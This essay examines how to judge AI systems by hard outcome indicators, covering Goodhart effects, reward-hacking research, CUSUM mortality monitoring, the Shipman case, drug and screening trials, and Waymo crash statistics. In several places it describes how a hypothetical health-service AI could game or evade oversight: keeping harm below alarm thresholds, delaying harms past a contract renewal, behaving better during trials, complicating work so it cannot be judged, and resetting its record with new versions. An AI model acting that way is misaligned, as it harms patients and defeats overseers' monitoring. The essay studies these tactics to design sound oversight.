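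The government does even better with a weight of 0.59 on the reading. A weight just below 0.68 adds almost no error from underusing the reading, but it reduces gaming enough to make the reading noticeably more informative. The improvement in this example is modest, about 9% of the squared error.

Keeping to 0.59 is difficult because, once the readings arrive, officials will be tempted to switch to 0.74, the weight that would then give the best estimate. If hospitals expect the switch, they will game more, and the weight will fall to 0.68. The same conflict between using information and keeping it informative arises when bank supervisors act on market prices. Competition makes restraint harder, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose out to banks that don't. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competitive markets to end up at the equivalent of 0.68.

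Ball's work suggests that an intermediary, such as a statistics office, could help by combining several measures into one score and giving less weight to those that are easy to manipulate. Officials could then use the score as fully as they liked, because the restraint would already be built into its weights. Whitmeyer (2019) found that in a large class of games with two possible actions, a decision-maker who arranges to observe less does just as well as one who can commit to a response.

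These results favour hard indicators, because a decision-maker should most reduce the weight given to the data that people can most easily manipulate. Frankel and Kartik suggest, for example, that credit scores should rely relatively more on the length of someone's credit history than on how much of their available credit they are using, if the history is harder to manipulate.

Frankel and Kartik's main result assumes that the decision-maker wants only accurate estimates and that effort to raise the reading does no good. But a government also wants hospitals to save lives, and a larger reward might lead them to do so. Frankel and Kartik accept that their advice could then reverse.

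### Why a limited evaluation leaves gaps

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing the task. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that it is a stable result of limited evaluation, and that developers can't remove it by fixing one loophole after another. Their central proof assumes that:

- quality has several dimensions;
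- the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are;
- the AI directs its effort partly according to what the evaluation rewards;
- the AI's resources are limited.

Suppose an AI must divide 10 units of staff time between emergency care, which affects the death count, and pain relief, which doesn't. Both matter equally to patients, and each produces a benefit equal to the square root of the time spent on it. Patients benefit most from a split of 5 and 5, which gives a total of √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47.

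Suppose the AI gives a weight of λ to its score and 1 − λ to what patients need. If λ is 0.5 and the score gives a weight of 1 to emergency care and 0 to pain relief, emergency care has a total weight of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and pain relief has 0.5. With square-root benefits, the AI maximizes its weighted total by dividing its time in proportion to the squares of these weights, which gives 8 units to emergency care and 2 to pain relief. The total benefit to patients falls to √8 + √2 ≈ 4.24.

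| Weight on the score, λ | Time for emergency care | Time for pain relief | Loss of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 23% |

Wang and Huang prove that the AI will neglect unmeasured dimensions to some extent whenever λ is above zero, but not that λ must be above zero or that the loss will be large. In this example, an AI that cares mostly about patients does almost no harm. The loss also shrinks if the measured and unmeasured dimensions improve together, as they would if better nursing both saved lives and relieved pain.

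Their second proof concerns AI agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a payment system. It also assumes that each pair of interacting tools creates at least one new way for the work to go well or badly. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 10 + 45 = 55 dimensions, and 100 tools create at least 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. An evaluator who runs five checks per tool could cover up to 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools but only about 10% with 100. Coverage tends towards zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of that number.

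An outcome measure such as a death count registers a fatal mistake whichever combination of tools caused it, so nobody has to list the combinations in advance. But in reply to a similar objection, Wang and Huang argue that a single score, however it is produced, gives the AI only one dimension of feedback. The AI can still neglect anything the score doesn't reflect, and a death count doesn't reflect most of a health service's mistakes, because they aren't fatal.

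These proofs assume that the AI does not alter the evaluation. Wang and Huang also conjecture that above some level of capability an AI will start working to weaken the evaluation, for example by producing work that is too complicated to judge. Making the AI more capable could then leave people worse off. They offer only a partial argument for this conjecture, but it is plausible because tampering becomes the easier option once honest improvements run out.

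### Training for the worst case

Developers could also train an AI on the assumption that its score is misleading. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving such as how human managers run a health service. They assume that under this policy the score, or proxy, has a known correlation *r* with the true goal. Many goals would fit that correlation, and their method trains the AI to do as well as it can under the worst of them.

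They prove that the improvement in the true goal over the reference policy is at least

*rP* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *P*²).

*P* is the gain in the proxy, and χ² measures how far the AI's behaviour departs from the reference policy. Both the proxy and the true goal are measured in standard deviations under that policy. Suppose *r* = 0.6 and the AI raises the proxy by 2. If χ² is 5, the guaranteed improvement in the true goal is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × √(5 − 4) = 0.4. If the AI departs further from the reference policy to get the same gain, and χ² is 8, the result is 1.2 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4, so the true outcome could be worse than before. The method penalises departures from the reference policy more heavily when the proxy tracks the true goal less closely.

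Liu and colleagues tested the method in five settings, including simulated traffic, a simulated pandemic and the training of a language model. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, which counted as much as infections in the true goal. A death count similarly leaves out how people live. Their systems did better in the worst case than those from the earlier method they built on, and remained competitive on the true goal.

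This responds directly to the extremal effect, but the guarantee covers only situations that occur under the reference policy. If human managers have never kept thousands of dying patients on ventilators, their records can't show how the death count relates to welfare when an AI does it. Someone also has to choose *r* without observing the true goal, and there is no established way to do so.

An indicator's average accuracy may matter less than whether an AI can exploit its mistakes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a less accurate monitor whose errors could not be exploited matched or beat more accurate ones.

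### Secrecy, lotteries and several measures

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) discusses how to make measures harder to game. One option is secrecy. If the regional AI doesn't know which villages' death records inspectors will study closely, it can't safely neglect any of them. But it is hard to keep this secret from an AI that drafts the inspectors' letters, and it might work out which villages they chose by tracking which of its decisions lead to questions.

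Secrecy also causes problems when it works. Residents can't check a measure they don't know about, and a company that loses a contract over a secret figure will reasonably call the decision unfair. The government could deposit its list of measures with a court at the start of the year and publish it at the end. Everyone could then see that officials had not changed the list to suit the results.

A lottery needs less secrecy, because the possible measures can be public. Suppose an AI must spend 10 units of resources to game any one of ten measures, and a good result is worth 30 units to it. If the AI knows which measure counts, it gains 20 units on net by gaming it. If the government draws one of the ten at random at the end of the year, gaming a single measure brings in only 3 units on average, and gaming all ten takes 100. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer on how random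 rewards can reduce gaming and improve effort.

A lottery could also correct the neglect in Wang and Huang's model, which treats the measured dimensions as fixed. If the government could measure both pain and deaths and chose between them at random, emergency care and pain relief would have equal weight on average, and the AI in the example would go back to dividing its time equally. A lottery doesn't help with anything that nobody can measure.

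Using several measures together is more predictable than a lottery. In the earlier table, a reward of 4 left the softer indicator with 20% of its variation due to quality. Suppose the government spreads the same reward over four indicators like it, each of which the AI must game separately. The reward on each is now 1, so the share due to quality returns to at least 80%. If one trick raises all four readings at once, such as altering a common database, that figure falls back to 20%.

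In a language-model test, Liu and colleagues compared their method with an ensemble, which combines several reward models. The ensemble improved the true result only slightly over the reference policy. Reward models that learn from similar data may well share weaknesses.

The government could instead choose its measures once it knows what went wrong. It could then hold an AI's neglect of pain relief against it, even if nobody had listed pain as a measure beforehand. However, officials who want to claim success could pick whichever measures make them look good, and an AI that advises them could suggest some. It would be safer for an outside body to choose the measures, ideally one that doesn't rely on the same AI for information.

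### Keeping an indicator out of training

Campbell compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. The vote counts had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until shortly before he wrote, hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. The census figures had no reward attached, which seems to have protected them better than the safeguards protected the vote counts.

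AI developers can try to create similar conditions by withholding an indicator from training. They might train a health-service AI on waiting times and test results but never on deaths, then use the death count to judge whether the training worked. In Frankel and Kartik's model, this sets *b* to zero for the death count, so the count depends only on quality. A low death count from this AI is better evidence than the same count from an AI trained to lower it.

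The separation is easy to lose. If developers keep adjusting the training until the death count improves, they are indirectly training on deaths. An AI that has read about health policy may also guess that someone will check the death count. And an indicator that never affects a decision can't correct anything, so *b* has to rise above zero at some point.

Even if developers use the death count only to decide which systems to keep, they may still select for gaming. Manheim and Garrabrant count evolutionary selection as one form of the pressure behind Goodhart effects. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate systems, of which ten happen to make the death count look good however badly they treat patients. Those ten pass, along with the best 99 of the other 990. Their share has then risen from 1% of the candidates to about 9% of the survivors.

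The developers might then build the next 1,000 systems from the survivors in the same proportions, and raise the standard so that again only a tenth of the honest ones pass. Each time they do this, the odds that a surviving system is gaming the indicator multiply by ten.

| Rounds of selection | Gamers' share if gaming always succeeds | Gamers' share if gaming succeeds 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
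| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 4% |
| 3 | 91% | 7% |

Withholding an indicator greatly reduces the pressure to game it, though the sceptic is right that some pressure remains. Picking one system out of 1,000 provides about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, whereas training can adjust a system many thousands of times. Selection can also only favour gaming that has already appeared, and a complicated deception is unlikely to arise by chance. The last column shows that a hard indicator helps too, because gaming spreads slowly when it often fails.

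This defence is weakest against an AI that can reason about how people will judge it. Such a system might devise a deception on its first attempt, without any training on the indicator, and a single round of selection would then favour it.

When a system fails, developers can reduce the pressure further by finding out why patients died and fixing the cause. They then learn more from each use of the indicator and need fewer attempts. If they instead discard the system and try others until one passes, each attempt is another chance for a system to pass by gaming the indicator. Developers could also limit how often anyone consults the indicator, record each use, and replace it after using it to decide several releases. With deaths, they could withhold the figures for some districts and switch to others later, but each new set of figures takes time to accumulate.

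## How long a hard indicator takes to show harm

Deaths take time to accumulate even if developers never train on them, and the harm usually continues in the meantime. Lag is the time between a harm and the moment its indicator justifies action. It has four parts:

lag = the harm's own delay + recording + accumulation + decision.

Suppose the regional AI closes a clinic in 2027, and a woman misses the breast screening she would have had there. Nobody finds her tumour until 2030, and she dies in 2033. The first delay is the six years between the closure and her death. The second is recording, the time before her death appears in a table, which can be short because American software codes most death certificates within a day. The third is accumulation, the wait for enough similar deaths to rule out chance. Officials then need time to investigate and decide what to do.

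Better software can record deaths faster, but it can't shorten the time an untreated cancer takes to kill. An AI optimising for the death rate can use this delay to get good readings without falsifying any. If its contract comes up for renewal in 2030, for example, it could cut cancer checks to save money immediately, and most of the resulting deaths would come after the renewal. Deaths from cutting ambulances would show up much sooner.

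### How many deaths it takes

If a place expects *D* deaths and they are independent of one another, chance typically moves the count by about √*D*. Something that raises deaths by a fraction *d* adds *dD* deaths. For that excess to reach three standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out chance,

*dD* ≥ 3√*D*, so *D* ≥ (3/*d*)².

An excess of 1% therefore needs (3/0.01)² = 90,000 expected deaths. Halving the excess quadruples the number needed.

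| Excess | Expected deaths needed | Extra deaths by then | Wait in a country with 3 million deaths a year | Wait in a town with 1,000 | Wait in villages with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 9 | Under a day | 3 days | 5 months |
| 50% | 36 | 18 | Under a day | 13 days | 1.8 years |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | Under a day | 11 months | 45 years |
| 1% | 90,000 | 900 | 11 days | 90 years | 4,500 years |

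The number of extra deaths before detection is *d* × (3/*d*)² = 9/*d*, whatever the size of the population. A subtle harm therefore kills more people before detection than an obvious one.

These waits are underestimates. An excess that averages exactly three standard deviations will fall short of the threshold about half the time, and a 90% chance of detecting a small excess requires counting roughly twice as many deaths. The formula also accounts only for chance variation in the number of deaths. A heatwave or an influenza outbreak can easily change a country's deaths by more than 1% over 11 days, and an error in the baseline can distort the estimated excess by as much. Chance is the main obstacle to detecting harm in a town, but in a large country it is the difficulty of predicting how many deaths to expect.

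Suppose a region has 10,000 deaths a year, and deaths double in a group that normally accounts for 1% of them. The increase would take nine years to show in the total, but only about a month in figures for the group alone, provided someone knew which group to watch.

### A running total that raises an alarm

Inspectors usually check the number of deaths every month or every year, rather than once after a fixed number of deaths, and each check adds to the risk of mistaking random variation for harm. Spiegelhalter and Best point out in *Shipman's statistical legacy* (2004) that even someone whose results are entirely normal will eventually look odd if tested often enough. Statisticians had met this problem on armaments production lines in the Second World War, and medicine later adapted the methods of industrial quality control.

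One such method is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a particular suspicion, such as that a doctor's patients are dying at twice the expected rate. If a period has *E* expected deaths and *O* observed ones, the observed count is 2^*O* × e^(−*E*) times as likely under a doubled rate as under the normal one. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.693*O* − *E*. Each period, the inspector calculates

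new total = old total + 0.693 × observed deaths − expected deaths,

and replaces any negative result with zero. An alarm at 3 means that the deaths since the total last left zero are about 20 times as likely under a doubled rate, because e³ ≈ 20.

Suppose a doctor would normally have five deaths a year.

| Year | Observed deaths | 0.693 × observed − 5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2.2 | 0 |
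| 2 | 6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 11 | +2.6 | 3.9 (alarm) |

Neither of the last two years would have triggered the alarm alone. *Debate*, a comparison of methods for monitoring surgeons, explains that the chart responds quickly when a good record turns bad because its total can't fall below zero. An ordinary year lowers the total by about 1.5, so without that floor, ten ordinary years would leave it at about −15. A doubled death rate would then take almost eight years just to bring it back to zero.

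If this doctor's deaths double to ten a year, the total rises by an average of 0.693 × 10 − 5 = 1.93 a year and reaches 3 in about 1.6 years. If they rise by half, to 7.5, the total rises by an average of only 0.2 a year and would take about 15 years to reach 3 at that rate. The alarm would probably come well before that, because the floor limits how far a run of low counts can lower the total, but a run of high counts raises it in full. This asymmetry also causes false alarms about innocent doctors.

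A chart that tests for a doubled death rate adds 0.693 for each death and subtracts the expected number, so it drifts downward on average when deaths rise by less than about 44% (0.693 × 1.44 ≈ 1). An AI that knew inspectors were using this test could keep its harm below that level and set off few alarms. Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022) note in *CGR-CUSUM* that the few charts that follow patients' survival continuously usually make the user choose the size of the increase in advance, and that a bad choice can cause false alarms. One precaution is to run a second chart that tests for a 50% rise. It adds 0.405 for each death and subtracts half the expected number, so if deaths rose by half, drift alone would take it to 3 in about 5.5 years.

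Such charts have been used to monitor English hospitals since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system at Imperial College London that covers 122 diagnoses and procedures and generates alerts every month. The system was critical in starting the investigation of Stafford Hospital, part of the Mid Staffordshire trust. But covering roughly 150 trusts takes about 18,000 charts, and some will cross the alert threshold by chance.

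### Harold Shipman and the doctors who resembled him

Harold Shipman, a family doctor whose murders passed as natural deaths, killed over 200 patients before police arrested him in 1998. Spiegelhalter and Best report that a CUSUM chart could in theory have exposed him by the end of 1985, 13 years earlier. By then he had killed, or probably killed, 64 people, so even in theory the chart would have been slow to detect him.

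The alarm was only theoretical because no one compiled death rates for individual family doctors, even though each death was on a certificate. Recording these rates was therefore the longest part of the lag. When Professor Richard Baker compared Shipman's certificates with those of other local doctors in 2001, he estimated 224 excess deaths among patients over 64. A year later, a public inquiry confirmed almost exactly that number of murders in this age group.

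The inquiry asked researchers at Imperial College whether routine monitoring would work. They linked several official datasets and charted deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors crossed the alarm threshold, including Shipman. A large share of the deaths among the other 11 doctors' patients happened in care homes, which probably explained their high rates. At the same rate, the 27,000 or so family doctors in England and Wales would have set off about 320 alarms.

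Someone has to investigate each alarm. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) describes the investigation of five of the 11 doctors, whose patients were dying at between 1.45 and 2.4 times the local rate for their age and sex. Two experienced doctors read the notes of 153 patients who had died. They found no evidence of poor care, but in 39 cases the notes contained too little for either of them to have been sure enough to sign the death certificate. The work was slow and expensive, even though it covered only one year for each doctor.

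Billett and colleagues were also uneasy about their own explanation. Care in nursing homes can be poor, so the extra deaths there may have been avoidable. An AI defending its record could offer the same explanation, and it would often be true.

From 2004, British patients registered with a practice instead of an individual doctor, so a murderous doctor's patients would be mixed with those of colleagues. Researchers used Scottish records to simulate 75 practices of 5,400 patients each, then added five or ten murders a year to one of them. They allowed only three years for detection, since doctors change practices and a killer who knew about the monitoring would move to avoid it. CUSUM charts were the most sensitive of the three methods tested, but their chance of detecting the murders was consistently above 50% only at ten murders a year, and they produced many false alarms. The researchers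 concluded that monitoring is at best a backstop for catching an unusually prolific killer, and that checking each death properly would do more good.

An AI that advises millions of patients would produce far more data than one doctor, so it would take less time to collect enough to show harm. But if each new version counts as a new system, the AI could escape detection on a chart by starting a new record, as a doctor can.

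### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Some harms are so rare that a test may end without a single case. Suppose an event has a probability *p* on each occasion and the occasions are independent. The chance of no events in *n* occasions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

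When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had performed a procedure more than 30 times without a disaster.

If a medical AI gives advice 3,000 times in a trial and nobody dies from it, its true rate of fatal advice could still be one in 1,000. If people then consulted it 100 million times, as many as 100,000 deaths would be consistent with the trial. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes three million consultations without a death. For the same reason, a self-driving car has to drive many miles before a clean record is strong evidence that it is safe.

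The rule holds only if the trial resembles later use. Three thousand consultations about sore throats provide little evidence of how safely a system handles chest pain, and a system that can recognise a trial may behave better during it. The people running the trial also have to find out about every death, including deaths at home weeks later.

### A heart drug and its misleading substitute

When deaths would take too long to count, researchers often measure something that changes sooner and is supposed to predict them. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppressed the extra beats. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), nobody knew whether the drugs also reduced the risk of death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a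 placebo.

The trial randomised patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment had already succeeded on the substitute measure. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The trial had stopped giving those two drugs in 1989.

The heart monitors worked correctly. Extra beats did predict death in untreated patients, but suppressing those beats with these drugs did not remove the danger, and the drugs did harm that counting heartbeats could not reveal. More accurate monitors would only have made people more confident that the drugs worked.

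The death count revealed the harm fairly quickly because deaths were common among these patients and the drugs more than doubled them. If the drugs had raised the death rate by only 5%, from 3.5% to about 3.7%, a trial of this size would almost certainly have missed the increase.

### AI in breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that method or to one in which an AI system scored each mammogram's risk, assigned it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas. The researchers could soon count the cancers that screening found, but they mainly wanted to measure interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

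| Cases per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, first 80,033 women | 6.1 | 5.1 | 2023 |
| Cancers found at screening, whole trial | 6.4 | 5.0 | 2025 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | January 2026 |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, gives the figures for the first 80,033 women, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives those for the whole trial. A higher detection rate is a promising proxy for better health, but it can mislead because some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. If the AI was finding dangerous tumours earlier, fewer of them should have appeared between screenings.

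Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI was not more than 20% worse, but it doesn't establish that AI was better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13. By the formula above, detecting a 12% change would take at least 625 expected cases.

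So the later result did not contradict the early substitute measure. The trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021, and the result on interval cancers came almost five years later. Interval cancers are themselves a substitute for deaths from breast cancer, which would take even longer to count.

### Predicting the long term from several measures

A single substitute can miss a route by which a treatment does harm, so economists have tried combining several. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines an experiment that records only short-term results with data that follow different people long enough to show how the same short-term measures relate to the long-term outcome. The index is the long-term outcome predicted from those measures. The method estimates the treatment's long-term effect by comparing the average index in the treated and untreated groups.

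Suppose closing clinics raises the share of patients with uncontrolled blood pressure by 10 percentage points and the share who miss cancer checks by 20. Long-term records from elsewhere link each point increase in uncontrolled blood pressure to 0.3 extra deaths per 10,000 people over ten years, and each point increase in missed cancer checks to 0.1. The predicted effect is 10 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.1 = 5 extra deaths per 10,000 people over ten years, and officials could have this estimate within a year or two.

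The method depends on three assumptions. First, the experiment must be fair, which random assignment ensures. Second, the treatment must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. Third, those measures must predict the outcome equally well in both groups of people. The second assumption failed for the CAST drugs, which killed in a way that the heartbeat count missed, and the two datasets alone can't show whether it holds. The third is doubtful for a powerful AI, because old records describe a society without it.

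Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme that had followed people for nine years. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from its early results and from records at three other sites. Using six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the true nine-year effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from using the full nine years of data. They propose building a library of indexes that have passed such tests for particular kinds of programme.

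The method performed less well in a broader test on nine long-running trials in development economics. It underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the short-term data omitted some of the ways the programmes worked. If it underestimates harms in the same way, a mildly harmful AI could appear harmless on an index.

Online companies have a lot of experience judging long-term effects from short experiments. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, most lasting between three days and three months. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, gathered the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched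 the decision after two months.

The exceptions often involve quality. Facebook turned off some of its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results. They worked harder to find what they wanted, which could look like greater interest, but gradually came back less often.

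As in these cases, an AI might please people without serving them well, and Sigerson and colleagues think chatbot developers may face a similar problem. They conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. But even their long-term measures are mostly things a company wants, such as daily users, and people can keep returning to a service that is bad for them.

### When the next model arrives first

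The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of an AI program called Transpara. Larsen, Lee and colleagues report in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) that version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, over a year before the results on interval cancers came out. They ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian screenings from 2009 to 2018, for which they already knew who had developed cancer.

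| Share of cancers given the highest risk score | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers that screening had found | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| 200 interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |

The new version was clearly better on cancers that radiologists had already found, but no better on those they had missed or that developed later. A clinic that judged the update by detection alone could easily have expected fewer interval cancers. The Swedish result is useful evidence about version 2.1, even though it didn't come from a test of that version.

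Medical software changes slowly compared with general-purpose AI. In late 2026 the leading developers are releasing new models weeks or a few months apart. Suppose the regional AI gets a new model every three months. A region with 10,000 deaths a year would normally have 2,500 in that time, so the smallest excess it could detect is 3/√2,500 = 6%. A model that raised deaths by 5% would cause 125 extra deaths and probably be replaced before the count could reveal it. The region would have used and replaced another 24 models by the time the woman who missed her breast check in 2027 died.

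Inspectors could keep one continuous record for the service across model changes. That would catch a fault shared by every version, but would dilute one found in a single version. Suppose four models each ran the service for three months, and one doubled the death rate while the others caused no extra deaths. Deaths for the year would rise by 25%, too little for a chart that tests for doubling. On the chart with five expected deaths a year, the three months at double the rate would add about 0.5 to the running total on average, and the total would be back at zero about four months later.

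Testing an AI on old cases with known outcomes is quicker, as it was for Transpara. This works well for a program that reads images, because a different reading doesn't change the image. It works less well for an AI that runs clinics, because nobody knows what would have happened to past patients if the AI had made the decisions.

A government could also leave the old model in charge of some randomly chosen districts for several years. Those districts would be a comparison group for harms that take years to appear, provided the records show which model made each decision. If the new model is better, people in those districts will be worse off in the meantime. Swedish women would have been worse off in a similar way if screening programmes had continued without AI until the interval cancer results were in, since AI was already finding more tumours.

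Introducing each model gradually limits the damage during the parts of the lag that more data can't shorten. In a country with three million deaths a year, a model that raised deaths by 1% would cause about 2,500 extra deaths in each month that officials spent investigating. If it were running only a region with 10,000 deaths a year, it would cause about eight a month.

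## Self-driving cars, an AI already judged by crashes and claims

American companies have introduced self-driving taxis one city at a time, while police, insurers and regulators have counted the crashes. This rollout is probably the longest test so far of an AI against outcomes that its maker can't simply declare good.

### How many miles without a death

In 2016 RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself. Road crashes had killed 32,719 Americans in 2013, about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths shows with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers after

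3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A fleet that did have deaths, but 20% fewer than human drivers, would need roughly 9 billion miles to show the difference. Human drivers would cause about 100 deaths over that distance, and 20 fewer is only twice the typical chance variation of √100 = 10.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported a total of over 220 million in March, so at that pace the fleet would have passed RAND's figure in July.

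People died in crashes involving Waymos during the period that the mileage covers. In January 2025 an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when, according to the company, a speeding SUV hit the cars behind it. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes a six-car pile-up that killed one person. The crash report published by NHTSA (2025), the federal road safety regulator, lists the Waymo's speed as zero. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of another empty Waymo, and a second car then ran over and killed the rider. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that police were looking for the second driver, who had fled. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) covers a third death, in Dallas in August 2026, after the period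 that the mileage covers. A car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane.

Waymo's software does not seem to have caused any of these deaths, although much of the detail about the first two comes from Waymo. A large enough fleet will eventually have a car in a fatal crash caused by another driver, so RAND's condition of no deaths at all is too strict for a fleet that size.

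A fairer comparison counts how often human-driven vehicles are in fatal crashes, whoever is to blame. Figures from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, imply a rate of about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary streets in the areas where Waymo operated up to 2024. At that rate, about six vehicles would be in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous, there would still be about a 6% chance of two or fewer and a 15% chance of three or fewer, so one overlooked crash would make a real difference to the evidence. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test fatalities separately.

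### Injuries, airbags and the choice of benchmark

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury data can show sooner how safe the cars are. The table uses Waymo's figures to June 2026 for ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas.

| Crashes in which | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Approximate count, Waymo / expected | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
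| Anyone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 / 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 / 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Anyone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 / 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the benchmark as exact, even though most of the argument is about the benchmark.

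Waymo's researchers developed the method in papers for the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. They take police records from the counties where Waymo operates, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. They also adjust for the 32% of American injury crashes that are thought to go unreported to police.

For IIHS's own comparison, a preprint titled *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 977 crashes involving self-driving cars from mid-2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even a scraped bumper, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the 736 crashes that remained after exclusions. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, or 1.28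 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate.

The two teams' benchmarks for injury crashes differ a great deal in one city.

| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | IIHS's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 |
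| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

The allowance for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles (1.33 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.96), but little of it in San Francisco. There, IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo used the county and gave extra weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice is reasonable, since a taxi downtown meets more hazards than a car in the suburbs, but it makes human drivers look five times as dangerous. The conclusion holds with either benchmark, because Waymo's injury rate in the city, 0.67, is about half the lower one, even though it includes minor injuries that IIHS would have left out.

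IIHS's results were less favourable in some cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 3% higher, though that figure is based on very few crashes. IIHS is independent of Waymo, but Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

Empty cars complicate the comparison too, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that someone was injured in 28% of reportable crashes of driverless cars from several companies, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless cars had people inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for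 about 42% of the difference. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by as much as injuries. This is a good answer for the crash rate, but it doesn't show how safe a passenger is.

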